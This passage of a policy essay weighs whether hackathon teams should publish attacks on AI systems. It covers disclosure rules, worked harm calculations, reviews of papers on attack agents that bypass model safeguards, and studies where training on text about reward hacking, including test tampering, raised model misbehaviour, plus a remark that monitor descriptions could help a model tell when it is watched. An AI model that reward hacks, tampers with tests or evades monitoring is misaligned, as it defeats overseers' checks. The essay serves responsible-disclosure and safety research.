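| The majority decides | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to publish | 0.01% | 14.3% |

If publication requires everyone's agreement, the most cautious person decides, and harmless work stays private as often as hazardous work would be published without that rule. Conjecture's requirement that all project members agree has this effect, which is a serious drawback for an ordinary benchmark.

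The calculation again assumes independent mistakes. Three teammates who have read the same write-up and want the same prize will tend to make the same mistake. If their errors matched completely, all three rules would fail 5% of the time. An outside reviewer is useful mainly because their errors differ from the team's. Apollo had a similar aim when it promised, in its earlier policy, to consult outside experts in high-stakes cases so that it wouldn't decide alone.

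A company could invoke the unilateralist's curse to silence someone who has correctly decided that the public needs to know about a flaw. The cautious majority may also share a mistaken belief about how dangerous a result is. The curse is a reason to find out why others disagree and to give their views weight, but it doesn't show that they are right.

How cautious the rule should be depends on how bad a wrongful release is compared with a wrongful restriction. Suppose that 30% of the projects that reviewers flag are hazardous. With the figures in the table, requiring all three people to agree is better than a majority vote only if a wrongful release is more than about 44 times as bad. Releasing an attack that could help someone cause a pandemic would easily pass that threshold. Releasing a dataset that makes scam messages slightly more convincing might not, in which case a majority vote would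 be enough.

Setting a date to reconsider each restriction makes it easier to justify giving every reviewer a veto, because a team whose work is wrongly restricted then loses six months instead of the whole project.

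## Whether publishing attacks helps defenders more than attackers

A committee can't weigh a wrongful release against a wrongful restriction without some idea of what publication does. Many security researchers believe that publishing an attack makes people safer in the long run. Their argument has three premises:

- Attackers will find the method anyway.
- Defenders can't fix a flaw they don't know about.
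- Once a method is public, defenders act on it faster than attackers do.

If all three are true, secrecy protects nobody and delays the repair. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) make a version of this argument for their open-source program, which automates security tests of AI systems. They accept that malicious people can use such tools to search products for weaknesses. But they argue that if researchers stopped publishing them, security would stagnate and only malicious people would have sophisticated tools. They expect this would lead to less secure systems, more costly incidents and more power for whoever had the tools.

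Lempinen and colleagues don't test this prediction. It also concerns what would happen if everyone stopped publishing, whereas a hackathon organiser decides about one artefact at a time. Researchers can publish most of their testing tools and still hold back a few working attacks. Lempinen and colleagues don't want unrestricted release either, since they ask users of their program to follow coordinated disclosure.

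### A lesson from software

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers borrowed the case for publishing attacks from software security without checking that it fits AI. They describe a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. A University of Washington team then built Grover, a fake news generator, to study the threat. The team published the code, reasoning that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published the result to show that holding it back was futile.

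Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. New software flaws are also easier to find than new scientific results, so an attacker may well find the same flaw even if nobody publishes it.

Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. He was following the customs of computer security, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

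### Would attackers find it anyway?

Whether publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. A government's disinformation unit may not need a hackathon's help, but a small-time fraudster might. It is therefore misleading to defend publication by pointing to the most capable attackers.

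Different parts of a project also help different people. A new insight is most useful to a skilled attacker who had nearly reached it. Finished code is most useful to someone who couldn't have written it, and almost anyone can use a working attack text.

Researchers sometimes justify publishing an attack by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would set this argument aside and have researchers ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is sensible, because otherwise each of five teams with the same attack could excuse itself by pointing to the other four. But they would also set aside the argument that a publication adds little to existing work. That goes too far for a reviewer assessing a single file, because withholding another copy of attack text that is already on a popular website protects nobody.

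### Do defenders need a public announcement?

Defenders need to know about a flaw, but researchers can tell them by private email. Defenders may also know about it already. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are often the most likely to discover a new form of misuse.

Publication is more useful when nobody knows who the defenders are. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and civil society groups, gives the example of realistic fake video. Such video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no software maker to notify. A researcher could tell people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking the claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping. The Partnership on AI also points out that it is hard to find the right people without announcing that the technology exists.

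A hackathon team that finds an attack on a downloadable model can write to the developer, but not to every small company that has built a chatbot on an old copy. A public warning could reach those companies, and it doesn't have to include the attack text. "This version can reveal confidential instructions, so replace it" is enough for a company that only has to install a newer version, but a company that wants to build its own defence may need the attack itself.

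Some knowledge of an attack is of little use for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, whose design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The dataset of fraudulent messages from the invented hackathon is more balanced between attack and defence, because a bank could train a filter on it.

### Do defenders act faster?

Defenders move fastest when one organisation can install the repair for everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this to be less common with AI misuse, which often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Telling the public to trust voices less would also make people doubt genuine calls.

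A common reply is that defenders can use the published system to train a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties with this. First, attackers can use the detector to discard the outputs it catches. When Grover's developers did this with generated articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Second, even a good detector may be impractical. One that caught fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people.

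Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on comparisons between fields, not on measurements of how quickly attackers and defenders act, and they leave out the wider benefits of open science. They also focus mainly on AI as a tool for attacking people. Publishing an attack on a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is closer to publishing a software flaw, because the developer can update the chatbot for all users at once. Their doubts about publishing apply most strongly to research on manipulation.

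Even in software, defenders don't always fix flaws quickly. Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported, although some of those reports were recent.

### How fast a fix has to be

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the speed of a fix matters. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month to trick a company's chatbot, and 2% succeed. A team publishes a better attack, which raises the success rate to 5% until the company releases a fix. The fix also stops some older attacks, so the rate then falls to 1%.

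If nobody publishes or reports anything, the fraudsters succeed 240 times in 12 months (12 × 1,000 × 0.02). If the team publishes and the fix arrives after d months, the total is

1,000 × [0.05d + 0.01(12 − d)] = 120 + 40d

This equals 240 when d is 3. Publication therefore reduces harm over the year if the fix arrives within three months and increases it if the fix takes longer.

A private report changes the total to 120 + 10d, because the success rate stays at 2% while the company works on the fix.

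| Fix arrives after | Successes if the team publishes | Successes if the team reports privately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 160 | 130 |
| 3 months | 240 | 150 |
| 6 months | 360 | 180 |
| Never | 600 | 240 |

If a fix would take equally long either way, private reporting is better. Publicity may embarrass a company into working faster, but in this example publication is better only if a private report would take more than four times as long to produce a fix, such as more than four months instead of one.

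A disclosure deadline helps when a company ignores a private report. Suppose the team waits three months and then publishes, and a fix follows one month later. The total is 60 + 50 + 80 = 190, which is worse than a prompt private repair but better than the 240 from staying silent.

For other figures, the break-even delay is

T × (p₀ − p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)

where T is the period that matters, p₀ is the success rate before publication, p₁ the rate after publication and p₂ the rate after the fix. Doubling the period to 24 months doubles the break-even delay to six, provided the fix keeps working. If publicity also doubles the number of attempts until the fix arrives, the break-even delay over 12 months falls from three months to about 40 days.

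The formula also implies that publishing helps defenders on balance only if the fix does more than undo the damage. If the fix only returns the success rate to 2%, the break-even delay is zero, because defenders gain nothing to offset what fraudsters gained before the fix.

In this calculation, publishing without any fix only does harm, adding 360 successful attacks over the year. This is a serious problem for manipulation research, where a complete fix is seldom possible. A public warning could be a partial fix, but it would have to push the success rate below 2%, not just below 5%. A bank can usually warn its customers without publishing the messages that work best on them.

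A defender of openness could fairly object that the comparison assumes attackers never find the method themselves. Suppose that, without disclosure, they would find it after two months and nobody would fix it. Silence would then lead to 540 successes (40 in the first two months and 500 in the next ten), and publication would lead to fewer if the fix arrived within ten and a half months. Much of the argument for publication therefore depends on what attackers would discover without it. But a private report that led to a fix within those two months would hold the total to 140.

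The calculation counts only successful attacks and assumes that the private report doesn't leak. It also gives no value to checking whether the team's claims are true.

### What withholding costs

A team can report that its attack works 70% of the time, but nobody else can confirm the figure without the attack. Nor can anyone else confirm Gray Swan's ranking of AI models without the attacks used to produce it. The Partnership on AI warns that without openness, researchers get less feedback, correct fewer errors and risk groupthink. An exaggerated claim can also lead a company to spend months defending against an attack that rarely works.

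Withholding material hurts outsiders most. Employees of a large AI company may still see it, but a student in a country with no AI laboratory probably won't, and hackathons are meant to attract such newcomers. The Partnership on AI also worries that small organisations will suffer if everyone expects an elaborate review that only large ones have the resources for.

Secrecy can also protect the organiser. Partnership on AI imagines a company that says it is restricting its research to be responsible but really wants to protect its intellectual property. A hackathon organiser could similarly use the word "hazard" to hide an experiment that hurt a volunteer, and an outsider who saw only that word couldn't tell whether the hazard was real.

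These are good reasons to object to secret decisions, but they don't show that every attack should be public. Confidential checks by an independent researcher and a public record of restrictions would address most of these objections. Neither would help the excluded student much, who could still use a test environment released without the attacks.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI's 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, aims to keep most research open while identifying the exceptions. It makes six recommendations, two each for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. All six have a practical equivalent at a hackathon.

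| Recommendation | What a hackathon could do |
|---|---|
| Researchers report what their work adds, why they did it, its possible consequences and the computing power it used | Ask for these on the submission form, so reviewers can judge how easily someone could copy the project |
| Researchers make it normal to discuss consequences | Have mentors raise misuse in their first conversation with each team |
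| Research leaders review consequences early | Read each team's plan before it builds anything |
| Research leaders commend people who identify risks | Let a team that reports a hazard keep its prize and ranking |
| Peer reviewers assess how seriously the authors have considered the consequences | Have judges score the quality of the discussion |
| Conferences and journals review the risks themselves in a separate process | Have hazard reviewers, not judges, decide what to withhold |

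The last two are separate so that authors don't lose marks for being frank about a serious risk. The white paper also advises against relying only on the authors' account, since they may have missed or hidden something.

For a risky paper that deserves publication, the white paper suggests removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. It reserves these restrictions for rare cases, with most research expected to be public.

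It also acknowledges that a published discussion of risks could serve as a "roadmap" for someone who wants to cause harm. Its remedy is to require the full discussion during review but remove parts of it before publication. A hackathon can easily copy this by asking about misuse on a private form instead of in the write-up.

The white paper suggests that authors should say more about consequences when their contribution is larger, but warns that this may tempt them to play down their contribution. Hackathon teams have less reason to play down their work because judges reward novelty. They may exaggerate instead, which could waste a reviewer's time but is less likely to let something dangerous through.

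These recommendations came out of discussions with researchers, and the Partnership on AI presents them as an untested first step. It admits that following them could take up time, annoy researchers or create a false sense of security.

### Naming a risk without reducing it

Researchers who build attack tools often mention the danger without offering a way to reduce it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews papers about AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. The 2026 version covers 54 papers published since 2023 and finds that 57% recognise that people could misuse the work, while only 15% report a concrete countermeasure.

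Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the researchers

- reported a newly discovered flaw to the people responsible
- told an AI company how they had got past its model's safeguards
- restricted access to their program for security reasons, or
- gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share to 33%.

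Of the papers, 91% describe some protection for the experiment itself, such as a sandbox or a person who approves the agent's actions. These measures guard against harm during the research, but they don't restrain someone who later downloads the agent and removes them. Researchers released their code for 39% of the papers. For another 11%, they withheld the full code but printed prompts that an attacker could use. Nine papers describe bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentions telling the company that made the model.

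Papers that acknowledged the danger were much more likely to include at least general advice for defenders (52% against 9%). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

The review relies on what researchers wrote in their papers, so it may miss precautions they took. A team may have contacted the AI company without mentioning it, and some of the 43% of papers with no statement on code availability may come from teams that deliberately kept their code private. In a very generous count, Happe and Cito treated all such silence as a precaution and included general advice, but still found a countermeasure in only 70% of the papers.

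None of this gives a rate for hackathons. Happe and Cito didn't study hackathon projects, and they excluded benchmarks and programs that only solve capture-the-flag puzzles. Most projects at a manipulation hackathon are far less dangerous than an agent that can attack a company's network. A weekend team has less time to think about misuse than researchers writing a paper, but an organiser may ask the team about it.

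The review suggests that the organiser should ask which files the team is withholding, which companies it has notified and what defenders should do now, because someone can check the answers. These questions are more useful than asking whether someone could misuse the project, which a team can answer by saying yes and expressing regret.

### What became of hackathon projects

The best evidence would be a published project that somebody misused, or one that a company used to improve a product's defences. The hackathon accounts described so far document neither. Apart's funding request leaves open whether anyone misused the work in its two major cases, and the demonstration of forged public comments doesn't show that the tool helped a forger or an agency.

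Those accounts weren't follow-up studies, so the lack of reported misuse or benefits is only weak evidence that there were none. Misuse is also hard to trace, because fraudsters don't disclose which datasets they use. Benefits should be easier to find. An organiser could write to each team after six and twelve months to ask whether anyone had used its work, and could ask the companies that received reports whether they had changed anything. This would give better evidence than any calculation with invented numbers, and for an event with 70 projects it would take a few days a year.

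### Published attacks as training data

AI developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include hackathon write-ups, code and datasets. A model trained on a description of an attack might repeat it to someone who asks. If the text includes a safety test's questions and answers, a model trained on it may score well on that test without being any safer.

Some researchers also suspect that text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work from January 2025. They generated documents that claimed Claude often reward hacks but included no demonstrations, then trained several models on them. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Training it instead on documents claiming that Claude never reward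 hacks lowered the rate to 3.5%.

The increase didn't appear in every model. Adding more realistic training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant removed almost all of the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that checked the model's code, but some milder effects remained. Hu and colleagues also used about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents that encouraged reward hacking, and they describe this large volume as a key limitation.

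The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* concluded from this experiment that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI systems more likely to carry them out. A later, larger experiment gives that claim only limited support.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary internet text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on text with invented documents added, making up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, some matching the invented documents and others new.

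| Training text | Bad choices in matching scenarios | Bad choices in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about bad behaviour had a small effect in matching scenarios and none in new ones. With only two options, random guessing would give the bad choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. After further training as an assistant, the model with the extra bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. But adding such documents only near the end of the initial training led to lasting increases in bad choices. The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and choosing an answer in a short scenario isn't the same as acting in the world.

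More realistic research also provides some evidence. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a paper by Anthropic and Redwood Research in which researchers saw signs in some tests that earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour. They also suspected that their model had learned from its training text to associate reward hacking with other bad behaviour. Telling the model in a line of instructions that reward hacking was acceptable seemed to break this association.

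A few gloomy write-ups from a hackathon are unlikely to change how a model behaves, because they contain too little text. Seventy write-ups of 10,000 tokens each total 700,000 tokens, about 1/200 of the 150 million that Hu and colleagues used in the Anthropic experiment and less than 1/7,000 of what Tice and colleagues added. Automatically generated datasets are more of a concern, since 100,000 conversations of 1,500 tokens each would match the Anthropic total. Even then, a developer would normally mix them with far more text about other things.

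Developers can filter out unwanted text before training, but a broad filter removes a lot. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged more than 9% of the main training text and worked less well than adding good examples. They still see a use for narrower filters, such as one that removes detailed descriptions of how people monitor an AI system's reasoning. Those descriptions might help a model work out when someone is watching, which matters for control exercises.

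A team can make filtering easier by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file. The string marks the file as one the team wants left out of training data, and developers can find it with an exact search. It also allows a rough check after training. A model that can complete the code has probably trained on text containing it, but failing to complete it doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the file.

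A canary string only works if developers look for it, and nothing forces them to. It also disappears when someone paraphrases the write-up, copies half a dataset or posts a screenshot. It doesn't stop a person from reading the attack and using it, and if every dangerous dataset carried the same string, an attacker could search for the string to find them.

Teams should still add a canary string to test questions and attack datasets, since doing so takes almost no effort. They can also put the files in a password-protected archive and print the password beside it. Most programs that collect text from the web won't open the archive, but researchers and attackers can both open it in seconds.
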